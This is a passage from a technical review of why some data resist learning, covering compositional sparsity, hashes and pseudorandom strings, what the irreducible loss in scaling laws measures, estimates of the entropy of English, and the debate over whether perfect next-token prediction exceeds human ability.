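A short description doesn't make data learnable, since a pseudorandom generator's output has one too. These experiments are still good evidence, because ordinary training found the compression, but they concern only the labels, which are a small part of the information in an image. Finzi and colleagues measured whole images from CIFAR-5M, a large set of small synthetic pictures. With $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, over 99% of the information still looked random, mostly because the models could not predict exact pixel values.

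### Compositional sparsity

Tomaso Poggio and his co-workers propose a different property, compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it is composed of at most polynomially many parts, each with a small, constant number of inputs. For $d$ inputs and an error of $\varepsilon$, a deep network with the same structure as the function needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ parameters, while a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$. With 10 inputs and an error of 0.1, these come to 1,000 and 10 billion parameters, ignoring constant factors.

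Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. Each step of a computation changes only a small part of the computer's memory, so a circuit whose gates each have only a few inputs can reproduce the computation.

This generality is also the theory's main weakness. Pseudorandom functions are efficiently computable, so they are compositionally sparse too, and sparsity therefore cannot separate learnable functions from unlearnable ones. Danhofer and colleagues accept this and conclude that sparsity explains why deep networks can represent a function efficiently but does not guarantee that they can learn it.

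In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, Poggio (2025), with GPT-5 as co-author, suggests that efficient training also follows, by a hierarchical search over possible structures. But a small circuit can be hard to find. For 100 input bits, there are more than $2^{1{,}700}$ ways to choose 100 gates with two inputs each. If an efficient search always succeeded, it would learn pseudorandom functions, and one-way functions could not exist.

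Danhofer and colleagues have a better argument, based on the training data. Any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if the data include examples for each of its parts, as in the parity experiments with written steps. The researchers suggest that large text collections contain many such intermediate results. If so, a function's learnability depends partly on how many of its intermediate steps people write down.

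### Staircases

Some functions provide their own intermediate steps. With inputs of $+1$ or $-1$, consider

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}.$$

The last term is a parity of 10 bits. If the output were that term alone, a learner searching by trial and error would have to test up to $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ sets to find those bits among 100. In the full sum, the first term makes the output correlate with $x_1$ alone. A learner that has found $x_1$ can multiply it by each of the other bits, and only $x_1x_2$ will correlate with the output. By repeating this step, the learner finds all the terms in ten rounds of at most 100 tests each.

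Danhofer and colleagues report a proof by Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors that gradient descent, applied one layer at a time to specialized networks, can learn "staircase" functions in polynomial time. In these functions, difficult patterns share parts with easier ones. Natural tasks with this structure might be learnable for the same reason, but how many have it is an open question.

### Random weights and perturbed networks

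Networks with typical weights can also be hard to learn, assuming that random constraint problems are hard to refute. Under this assumption, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) considers networks with one hidden layer and random weights, for example from a normal distribution, and proves that no efficient algorithm succeeds for most of these networks on every input distribution. It follows that no property shared by at least 90% of the random networks can make learning easy by itself. However, the result lets an adversary choose the input distribution, even after seeing the weights.

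Smoothed analysis tests whether hardness survives small random changes to a problem. It does not survive for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, for which *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that works with high probability when the weights are slightly perturbed. The earlier hardness result for perturbed weights, from *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, applies to networks with two hidden layers, and to those with one if the inputs are slightly perturbed random bits instead of Gaussian vectors.

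| Hidden layers | Inputs | Weights | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | chosen by an adversary | random | none, if random constraint problems are hard to refute |
| one | Gaussian | slightly perturbed | exists |
| one | slightly perturbed random bits | slightly perturbed | none, if local generators exist |
| two | Gaussian | slightly perturbed | none, if local generators exist |

These results say little about natural data, because photographs and sentences resemble neither Gaussian vectors nor random bits.

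A more realistic assumption is that natural data lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the data have coordinates. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, proved that learning can still be hard under this assumption, even if there is a limit on how sharply the surface bends. Learning becomes feasible if the surface also has a small enough volume, because a manageable number of examples then covers it closely and the learner can fill in the gaps between them.

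### Working backwards from effects to causes

Natural processes produce effects from causes, but a predictor often has to infer the causes from the effects, which can be harder. For example, a novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to infer it from those clues. One-way functions are the extreme case of this asymmetry, but the asymmetry can also arise in data that nobody designed to be hard to predict.

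Finzi and colleagues ran the cellular automaton rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row with $h$ of the starting cells hidden. A predictor that makes full use of the visible cells has a loss of only about $h$ bits on that row. The models reached this loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with $h$, as it would in a search through all $2^h$ settings of the hidden cells.

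In a second experiment, a random process chose each of 512 symbols with probabilities that depended only on the previous symbol. The researchers showed the model some of these probabilities and hid the others. This inverse problem was easy because the model could estimate the hidden probabilities by counting how often one symbol followed another, which the program that produced the data did not do.

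Inverse problems in science can also be easy. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick describe how cosmologists infer about ten basic parameters of the universe from some $10^{12}$ numbers recorded by the Planck satellite. The analysis undoes the physical process in four steps:

| Step | Numbers going in | Growth of the work | Approximate operations, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite readings to sky maps | $10^{12}$ | $n$ | $10^{12}$ |
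| Sky maps to background radiation | $10^9$ | $n^{1.5}$ | $3 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Background radiation to its statistics | $10^8$ | $n^2$ | $10^{16}$ |
| Statistics to basic parameters | $10^4$ | $n^3$ | $10^{12}$ |

The process has many steps, but each has a feasible inverse that loses little information. Scientists tend to study the quantities they can recover, so this favorable example provides little evidence about how common hard inverse problems are elsewhere.

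### Hashes, keys and compressed files

Some real training data are designed to look random, even in computer code. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) argues that code is unusually easy to learn because its rules are strict, its errors are local and its patterns recur across projects. But code files also contain passwords, access keys and hashes, which are fixed-length strings computed from other data. Finzi and colleagues use configuration files full of such strings as an example of data with almost nothing to learn.

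The strings differ in what a predictor would need:

- A randomly generated key is unpredictable the first time it appears, even with unlimited computing time. If it appears again, the predictor can copy it.
- An encrypted file looks random to every fast predictor without the key.
- A SHA-1 hash has 40 hexadecimal digits, or 160 bits. If the original file came earlier in the text, a program could compute the hash quickly. Otherwise it costs a fast predictor about as much as 53 ordinary tokens at 3 bits each.
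- A compressed file needs no key. A predictor that unpacks it while reading can use any regularities that the compression program missed.
- Base64, which writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, is only a change of alphabet. The result is as predictable as the data inside.

People who prepare training data often treat these strings as junk. The filters in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) detect runs of at least 64 base64 characters and long hexadecimal sequences. *OpenCoder* (2024) checks code files for long unbroken strings, which it describes as often "meaningless content such as base64 data". *On the validity of pre-trained transformers for natural language processing* (2021) describes a simpler rule, which substitutes a placeholder for every valid hexadecimal number of seven or more characters. Taken literally, this rule also replaces the ordinary word "defaced".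 Because of such filters, how many of these strings a model is trained on depends on the people who built its data set as well as on how common the strings are.

Nobody seems to have published a count of pseudorandom strings in a large training corpus. *Rho-1* (2024) has the nearest measurement. It tracked the loss of a model with about a billion parameters as it trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. Of some 320,000 test tokens, 11% kept a high loss throughout training. This is at best a rough upper bound on the share of pseudorandom tokens in that corpus. Many words are hard to predict because a writer could have continued in several ways, and a larger model might have learned some of the 11%.

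### Does more computing keep uncovering structure?

If natural data contain a lot of hidden but learnable structure, better models should be able to predict tokens that weaker ones can't. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual test tokens across more than 100 training runs and found many that behave this way. A typical token's loss stays high at first, drops over a fairly short period and then levels off. The average loss curve is smooth because it combines many such drops at different times.

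The timing is similar in runs with different random seeds, so it depends mainly on the token and its context. Common words come early, while rare words, code and tokens that depend on distant context come later.

The same pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues varied the size of the model and kept the training data at 10 billion tokens. A token that only the larger models can predict follows a pattern that the smaller ones failed to learn, so it is not noise. But the largest models used only about 12 times as much computation per token as the smallest, and some tokens remained unlearned. The study therefore shows that some apparent noise is learnable, but it does not show how much of the rest is.

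In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, a model had to give the results of calculations of ten different lengths, modulo 23. It learned the shorter calculations before the longer ones. Until it learned a given length, its loss on those calculations was about 4.5 bits, close to that of guessing at random among 23 answers, even though each calculation completely determined its answer.

Both findings fit the expectation of Finzi and colleagues that more computing will keep revealing structure in natural data.

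If more computing makes a token in new text predictable, the token had structure all along, but a token that stays unpredictable may be random or merely too hard to predict. Researchers could sharpen the test by adding coin flips, output from strong pseudorandom generators and problems of graded difficulty to the test data. If the loss on the remaining natural tokens kept falling with every increase in computing while the loss on the coin flips stayed flat, the hardness results would matter little for most of those tokens. If the loss on the natural tokens also stayed flat over many orders of magnitude of computing, the loss curve could not show whether they were random or had hidden structure. Researchers would then need to know something about the source, for instance that an unpredictable string is the hash of a file the model has already read.

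## What the irreducible loss in scaling laws measures

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit it to the losses of many training runs. It usually includes a constant, the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the data set become. Many papers take this constant to be the entropy of text, but it also includes any apparent randomness, which is text that is predictable in principle but that the models in the fit can't predict.

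### The fitted law

The most common form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The term $A/N^\alpha$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^\beta$ is the extra loss from limited training data. Both shrink toward zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, which leaves $E$. Scaling laws usually give the loss in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

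Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the losses of over 400 language models and got $E = 1.69$ nats per token. For their model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.92 nats per token, so $E$ makes up 88% of the predicted loss.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in that paper and estimated $E = 1.82$, with a standard error of 0.03. The estimates differ mainly because the original optimizer stopped too early. The new formula predicts nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, 1.97 nats, but puts the reducible part, the loss above $E$, at 0.16 nats instead of 0.23. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports $E = 1.91$ from a fit to 217 of the smaller runs, or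 1.89 when the fit used the logarithms of the losses.

### Why the constant is hard to determine

No training run reaches the limit, so $E$ is always an extrapolation. The standard procedure, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) sets out, starts a numerical optimizer from 4,500 combinations of the five constants and keeps the best result. But *Skaling* (2026) points out that the data constrain $E$ only weakly, because the other constants can shift to compensate for an error in it. It instead subtracts the losses of pairs of runs, which cancels $E$, then fits the other constants to the differences and calculates $E$ last. This removed most of the standard formula's extrapolation error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the standard formula fits the original runs well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute grows.

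*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the newest fit. It uses 28 sets of openly available models and measures loss per byte on web text from August 2026, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. The best-fitting value of $E$ is 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits. Values from 0.260 to 0.352 fit almost as well, but the researchers capped the range at 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a model outside the fit, had already reached that loss. Depending on where $E$ lies between 0.260 and 0.334, 0 to 22% of that model's loss is still reducible.

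Newer models have also reached losses below an earlier estimate of the irreducible loss. In one comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues keep an older estimate of 0.437 nats per byte for C4, a collection of web text from 2019. DeepSeek-V3-Base and GLM-4.5-Base have losses of 0.430 and 0.417 on the same text. Both models may have seen some of these pages in training, so their losses don't prove that the older estimate was above the entropy of C4.

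### True randomness or structure out of reach

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues proposed what is now the usual interpretation. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the shrinking term as the divergence between the data and the model. To justify this, they had to assume that an infinitely large transformer trained on unlimited data could model the data exactly.

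For images of 8 by 8 pixels, they found a constant of 3.12 nats per token. Their formula puts a model with a billion parameters only 0.02 nats per token above that, or about 4 nats for a whole image of 192 tokens. A small gap can still matter, because larger image models kept improving at classifying pictures after fine-tuning, even where the prediction loss had nearly leveled off. They fitted no constant for language, because they couldn't yet meaningfully estimate its entropy even with the largest models.

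Later papers often leave out the assumption. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) describes $E$ as the entropy of natural text, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls it "precisely the Bayes-optimal loss", meaning the loss of the true distribution. In general, however,

$$E = H + K,$$

where $H$ is the true entropy of the next token given its context and $K$ is the divergence that remains in the limit.

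On the statistical reading, $K$ is zero and $E$ is true randomness, because writers could have continued the text in several ways. On the computational reading, $K$ is positive because the context at least partly determines some tokens that models of this kind can't work out at any practical size.

One loss curve shows only the sum. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a corpus are random blocks of 16 bits, each of which costs any model 11.1 nats. If the constant for the rest of the text is 1.82, the constant for the mixture is

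$$0.99 \times 1.82 + 0.01 \times 11.1 \approx 1.91.$$

If the output of a strong pseudorandom generator replaces the coin flips, the entropy falls by about 0.11 nats per token, since only the seed is random. But the loss curve stays the same, because a noticeable change would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips.

Checking a model's confidence doesn't distinguish between the two readings either. A model is calibrated if, for example, tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% appear 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 45 models and found that correcting their probabilities lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. But a model that gives each bit of a pseudorandom generator's output a 50% chance of being 1 is also perfectly calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared separately trained models, whose disagreements reveal some of their errors. This comparison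 misses errors that all the models share, and on generator output they would all predict 50%.

### Experiments that could separate the two readings

One way to test whether a model's loss is all randomness is to change the order in which it predicts the data. The total entropy of a data set is the same in every order, so if the loss is higher in one order, some of that loss isn't randomness. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the states of the cellular automaton rule 30 before and after eight steps. Their loss reached the entropy when the models predicted forwards in time, but stayed above it when they predicted backwards.

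They found a similar effect in chess records. The moves determine the final position, so a record has the same entropy whether the position comes first or last. Once the models had enough compute to learn more than surface statistics, their loss was higher when the position came first. They also cite studies in which models predicted English better from left to right than from right to left. Some of the right-to-left loss therefore comes from limited computation, but this doesn't show how much of the irreducible loss in ordinary left-to-right prediction does.

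If a different architecture, or more serial computation per token, lowered the constant for the same text and context, that would also be evidence that part of the old constant was not randomness. Looped models gave a result of this kind on rule 54, where writing out intermediate rows shortened the total description. On web text, *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that three of four models had almost identical losses at long context lengths. But all four are transformers of the same general type, so they may share limits.

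Extra context that reveals a hidden cause is harder to interpret because it can lower the entropy itself, but $c$ bits of context can lower it by at most $c$ bits on average. If 100-bit hints lower the average loss on a passage by 300 bits, at least 200 bits of the original loss were not random.

Adding known amounts of pseudorandom text would test the fitting method. In the example with 16-bit blocks, the fitted constant should rise by about 0.09 nats. If it doesn't, the method can't measure the entropy of ordinary text that accurately either. Even if it does, the part of the constant that comes from ordinary text remains ambiguous.

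### Estimates of the entropy of English

Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next character of a text. As Scheibner and colleagues recount, he concluded that the entropy per character levels off once the reader has seen about 100 characters. Hilberg argued that the same data fit a decline proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ characters, which would eventually bring the entropy per character to zero. Other researchers got tighter bounds by having people bet on the next character.

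Language models can extend the guessing game to much longer texts. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on C4 was still falling after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off, although it fell more slowly than Hilberg's data suggest. The loss on poetry was higher and seemed to level off. They also measured correlations without a model and found weak correlations between characters thousands of places apart in C4.

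Distant characters may depend on each other directly, or the reader may gradually learn something that affects the whole text, such as its topic. In either case, a constant fitted to models with a short context window includes loss that a longer window would remove. No model can avoid this loss using only the shorter context, but it isn't a fixed property of English.

The decline with context length may also explain the shape of scaling laws. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses this decline, along with the decay of correlations between tokens, to predict how fast the loss falls as training data grow. Its predictions agreed well with experiments on two text collections. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law from Hilberg's hypothesis about entropy.

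Other recent estimates use different methods. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a model loss of 2.56 nats per token, which is about 1 bit per character and close to Shannon's figure. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) counts which character follows each recurring string in Project Gutenberg books, without using a language model, after removing everything except letters and spaces.

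| Method | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| People guessing the next character | printed English | about 1 |
| Average loss of a language model | English texts | about 1 |
| Counts after recurring strings | Gutenberg books, letters and spaces only | 0.77 |
| Lowest loss so far (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) | web text, August 2026 | 0.48 per byte |
| Constant from the newest fit | web text, August 2026 | 0.46 per byte (0.38 to 0.48) |

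The rows aren't directly comparable because the texts differ. Under either interpretation, the lowest loss so far is an upper limit on the entropy of that web text, apart from sampling error. The counting method probably overestimates the entropy because it can only use strings that occur often enough in the sample, so it misses long-range patterns.

The counting method also gives 0.74 bits per character for long prose by GPT-5, almost the same as for the books. But Finzi and colleagues note that programs that sample text from a model use pseudorandom numbers, so the model, the prompt and the seed determine the whole output. With a 128-bit seed, a book-length text would have at most 128 bits of entropy given the model and the prompt, although at 0.74 bits per character the estimate would be hundreds of thousands of bits. Some of the apparent randomness in web text that includes such writing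 therefore comes from a short seed.

### Structure and apparent noise in text, images and video

Finzi and colleagues use published scaling laws to estimate how much of a large data set is structure and how much looks like noise. They write the data term as $(D_0/D)^\beta$ and calculate the area between the training curve and its final level, which is their prequential estimate of epiplexity. For a data set of $M$ tokens and unlimited computing, the epiplexity $S$ and time-bounded entropy $H_\infty$ are

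$$S = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}M^{1-\beta}, \qquad H_\infty = M E + D_0^{\beta}M^{1-\beta}.$$

All of $E$ thus counts as apparent noise. Putting their constants into the formula for a trillion tokens gives:

| Data | $E$ (nats per token) | Epiplexity (billions of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.69 | 90 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.14 | 1.3 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.68 | 3.1 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.30 | 5.0 |
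| Images, 16 × 16 learned codes | 4.23 | 14 |
| Images, 32 × 32 learned codes | 3.32 | 14 |
| Video, learned codes | 1.15 | 7.5 |

The learned codes come from a separate network that compresses each picture into a small grid of symbols. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the codes raise the epiplexity of images because they let the model concentrate on larger features instead of exact pixel values. Text has by far the most structure, but even in text, structure makes up only about 3% of the total information. For a budget of $10^{25}$ operations, roughly what it took to train Llama 3 70B, Finzi and colleagues also estimate that text has the most structure and images the least.

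The row for text uses the original Chinchilla fit. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, $E$ rises to 1.82 and the epiplexity falls to 71 billion bits, still far more than for images or video. The values of $E$ aren't comparable across rows, because a token may be a piece of a word, one color value of a pixel or a code for part of a picture.

The estimates assume that the same power law holds from early in training onward and at model sizes far beyond those fitted. They also use the area under the curve as a program length, which isn't rigorous. For images and video, Finzi and colleagues had to convert older laws that didn't count all of the models' parameters, and this alone raised the constant for video from 0.95 to 1.15.

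The loss can be split into reducible and irreducible parts without assuming that the irreducible part is the data's true entropy. It could also be time-bounded entropy, which includes both true randomness and structure that a predictor can't learn within its time limit. But the fits cover only transformers, so the irreducible part also includes the loss from any pattern that transformers never learn.

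## Whether perfect next-token prediction exceeds any bounded mind

Some text is easy to produce but impossible to predict quickly. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) used this asymmetry to argue that training on human text doesn't limit a language model to human ability. The AI safety researchers Jan Kulveit and Paul Christiano agreed with that conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. They doubted that one can infer much about predictors with limited resources from the difficulty of perfect prediction.

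### Yudkowsky's examples

Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its two factors. Whoever made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the factors. A person can also write a sentence and quickly compute its hash. If the page shows the hash first, predicting the sentence means inverting the hash function. Yudkowsky didn't expect GPTs to factor products of large primes. He used the example to show that a predictor may need more intelligence than the person who wrote the text.

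His other examples don't involve cryptography. Scientists learn their results by running the experiment, while a predictor of their paper has only the earlier sections. People may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Someone making up nonsense words can type "mongo", but a predictor would need a great deal of information about that person to predict it. Giving "mongo" a probability of 20% would result in a loss of 2.3 bits, compared with 23.5 bits for treating it as five random letters.

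Yudkowsky concludes that the task GPTs train on is "harder than being an actual human" and that a model able to solve it would probably not think like a human.

The examples are hard to predict for different reasons. A product of two primes determines its factors, so a predictor with unlimited time could find them. The text before a results section usually doesn't determine the results, so even an unlimited predictor would have some loss. A predictor that understood the subject better than the authors could still guess the results better than they could have before the experiment.

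### Kulveit's and Christiano's replies

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Kulveit agreed that the prediction task has no ceiling at human intelligence. But he pointed out that human brains also try to minimize error in predicting sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would require understanding practically everything about the universe. People fall far short of that because their resources are limited, and the same applies to language models. Both have to use their resources where they reduce error most. Trying to predict lottery numbers doesn't give people the ability to do it. Kulveit therefore thought that the existence of very hard predictions "does not inform us about what GPT-x will learn".

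In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve a GPT's task. This refutes the argument that a model can't gain abilities beyond those of the people it learns to imitate. He agreed that, if the standard for both is perfection, it would be false to call a GPT's task harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve.

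Kulveit accepted the refutation but replied that comparing the difficulty of two tasks makes sense only if each has a required level of performance. Predicting the signals from a retina well enough to live as a typical human is easier than predicting web text almost perfectly. If the standard for text is GPT-4's actual performance, neither task is clearly harder, because GPT-4 and humans would each fail at the other's task.

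Christiano made a similar point on the EA Forum, where Yudkowsky had also posted the argument. In his example, you play rock paper scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking RSA, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player can win a third of the time by ignoring the encrypted move and choosing at random, and that result isn't impressive just because perfect play is hard.

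### The ideal predictor and the best feasible one

We can state the disagreement with three quantities. Let $H$ be the entropy of the text, $L_T$ the lowest expected loss of any next-token predictor with running time $T$, and $L_{\text{train}}$ the loss that a real training run reaches within that limit. Then

$$H \le L_T \le L_{\text{train}}.$$

The ideal predictor in Yudkowsky's argument reaches $H$. If factoring is hard, no efficient predictor can reach $H$ on the list of products, so no mind with realistic computing time could be this ideal predictor. A large quantum computer could factor the products, but other one-way functions would probably still be hard for it to invert. Kulveit and Christiano are interested in $L_{\text{train}}$, which could be far above $H$.

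The factoring example also doesn't show that a machine can predict better than a person, because neither can factor the products. Showing that a machine can would require text on which human loss is above $L_T$ for a feasible $T$.

### The cost of one factorization

Take two random primes of 1,024 bits whose product has 2,048 bits. There are about $2^{1{,}013}$ primes in the relevant range, so each costs about 1,013 bits. The table gives approximate losses in bits:

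| Order and predictor | Product | First prime | Second prime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes first, fast predictor | 0 | 1,013 | 1,013 | 2,026 |
| Product first, unlimited predictor | 2,025 | 1 | 0 | 2,026 |
| Product first, predictor that can't factor | 2,040 | 1,013 | 0 | 3,050 |

With the primes first, a fast predictor multiplies them and gets the product for free. With the product first, an unlimited predictor only has to guess which factor comes next, which costs 1 bit. A predictor that can't factor pays about 1,000 bits for the first prime and then finds the second by division. (It could save about half of this with a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996, which quickly finds the rest of a factor from the first half of its digits.)

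At Chinchilla's loss, encoding its 1.4 trillion training tokens would take about four trillion bits, so these 1,000 bits are a four-billionth of the total. Even if the corpus contained a million such lists of three numbers, learning to factor would lower the average loss by only 0.025%. To get this saving, the model would have to discover an algorithm that nobody has published, so limited training resources would be better used to improve its predictions of ordinary text.

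The hash example also shows how a good predictor can be a poor generator. A commenter in the *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* discussion noted that a program could generate a matching pair by choosing a sentence first, computing its hash and printing the hash before the sentence. This method doesn't help a next-token model during training, because the real hash comes from a sentence it hasn't seen, so its best strategy is to give every possible digit the same probability. When it generates text, it then prints a random hash followed by an unrelated sentence. A predictor can do better when the hidden text has little entropy. If the text is one of a million common passwords, for example, the predictor can hash all of them and look for a match.

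### Why the order matters

The order of the data does not affect the total loss of a predictor with enough resources. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the 81 entries of the multiplication table. A predictor reading $3 \times 4 = 12$ forwards has a loss of 3.17 bits on each factor and none on the answer. Reading backwards, it has a loss of 2.76 bits on the 2, 1.58 on the 1, 2 on the 4 (because four entries have the answer 12) and none on the 3. The total is 6.34 bits either way.

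With a one-way function, the order matters for every fast predictor. Let $f$ be a one-way permutation, $X$ a random string of $n$ bits and $Y = f(X)$. Finzi and colleagues prove that for every constant $c$ and all sufficiently large $n$,

$$H_{\text{Poly}}(Y) + H_{\text{Poly}}(X \mid Y) > H_{\text{Poly}}(X) + H_{\text{Poly}}(Y \mid X) + c \log n,$$

where $H_{\text{Poly}}$ is time-bounded entropy with a polynomial time limit. The gap comes almost entirely from predicting $X$ given $Y$, where a low loss would amount to inverting $f$.

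They also show that if a fast model can predict such pairs in both orders and predicts $f(x)$ well from $x$, it must violate Bayes' theorem, which requires a pair to have the same probability in either order. In the factoring example, a model that can multiply but not factor gives the same three numbers a probability of about $2^{-2{,}026}$ in one order and $2^{-3{,}050}$ in the other.

### Experiments in both directions

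Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the factoring example on a small scale. The total loss was 22.2 nats (32 bits) with the factors first and 30.2 nats (43.6 bits) with the product first. Seeing the product lowered the loss on a factor by only 0.57 nats. But the 32-bit loss is an upper bound on the entropy, so if all pairs of primes are equally likely, there are at most about four billion of them, and an ordinary program could easily find the factors. The gap therefore shows what these networks failed to learn, not a limit on all fast predictors.

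The rule 30 experiment by Finzi and colleagues, in which models reached the entropy when predicting eight steps forwards but not backwards, has the same limitation. They ran rule 30 on rings of cells of various sizes and describe it as a conjectured one-way function, but it is easy to invert when there are only eight steps and the whole final row is visible. The formula used to attack the rule 30 cipher can reconstruct a row from the row after it and two adjacent cells of the row itself. Those two cells have four possible combinations of values, so each row has at most four predecessors. A fast program can therefore find every possible starting row, since there are at most $4^8 = 65{,}536$ of them whatever the size of the ring.

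Natural language shows a smaller effect. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models with about 405 million parameters to predict text in both directions. The loss on English was 2.880 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, a difference of 0.76%. For French the difference was 2.65%. Forward prediction was better in all eight languages they tested, and the gap grew with context length, which suggests the gap depends on long-range structure. Shannon noticed in 1951 that people found guessing letters backwards much harder, although their scores were only slightly worse.

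### Does the task have a human ceiling?

The dispute involves three claims that need different evidence: that performance on next-token prediction is not capped at human level, that training pushes models toward the ideal predictor, and that a trained model will surpass the people who wrote its training text.

Yudkowsky, Kulveit and Christiano all accept the first claim. Factoring and hashing prove it for the ideal predictor. For feasible predictors, the better evidence is that language models already predict ordinary text very well. The models' best loss on recent web text is about half that of people guessing the next character of printed English, a large gap even though the texts differ.

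### Does training push a model toward the ideal?

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, support the second claim with a theorem about recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Suppose a test reads a real beginning and the next $k$ tokens, and flags a model's continuations as fake more often than real ones, by a margin of $\alpha$. Making the flagged continuations less likely then lowers the model's loss by at least

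$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

nats per token. For 10 tokens and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 0.00025 nats. If a slightly larger network can't lower the loss by that much, no small test can have such a margin. Minimizing the loss therefore removes flaws that small tests could detect, even if nobody knows what those tests are.

This seems to contradict the factoring example, which Cao and Vempala also discuss. A small test can multiply the two factors and compare the result with the product, so a model that passes it has to factor. The explanation is the running time. The network's size grows only polynomially with $k$, but the bound on its running time contains the factor

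$$(k2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest margin allowed. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about $10^{4{,}010}$ even with the hidden constant set to 1. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each network size. Gradient descent can miss it, as the experiments with parity functions show.

Training can still teach a model to do more computation than the process that generated its data, if the model has enough resources for the extra work. When Finzi and colleagues hid up to five starting cells of rule 30, their models learned to make full use of the visible cells, although the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden ones. This supports Kulveit's view that a model learns what it can with its limited resources, and gives no reason to expect it to approach the ideal on hard inverse problems.

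### Will a trained model exceed its authors?

Even a perfect predictor of human text doesn't necessarily write better than humans. On the EA Forum, a commenter called titotal gave the example of a model trained only on human chess games. To predict the champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, it might have to predict his mistakes. If it then played by predicting Carlsen's next move, it would make the same mistakes and lose to a chess engine.

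Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If game records named the winner first, a model could play to win by continuing a text that says its side won. This would favor better moves, but how much better would depend on how the human players in the records won. In the chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues, models trained with the final position placed before the moves had a higher loss but learned more structure. After further training, they matched models trained with the moves first on chess puzzles and were better at judging which side was ahead. The experiment didn't test for superhuman play.

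Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful reasoning internally, as a means of predicting human text, or in the human reasoning it predicts. One test is to have a model predict the outcome of a news story, either directly or by first predicting how a person would reason about it step by step. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected models to become much smarter than humans in the limit, but also expected AI to transform the world well before then, so experiments would have to answer the question.

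When a model outdoes human authors, next-token prediction alone may not explain it. Companies also train their models with reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer whether or not a person would have written it.

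## Whether low loss shows that a model represents its source

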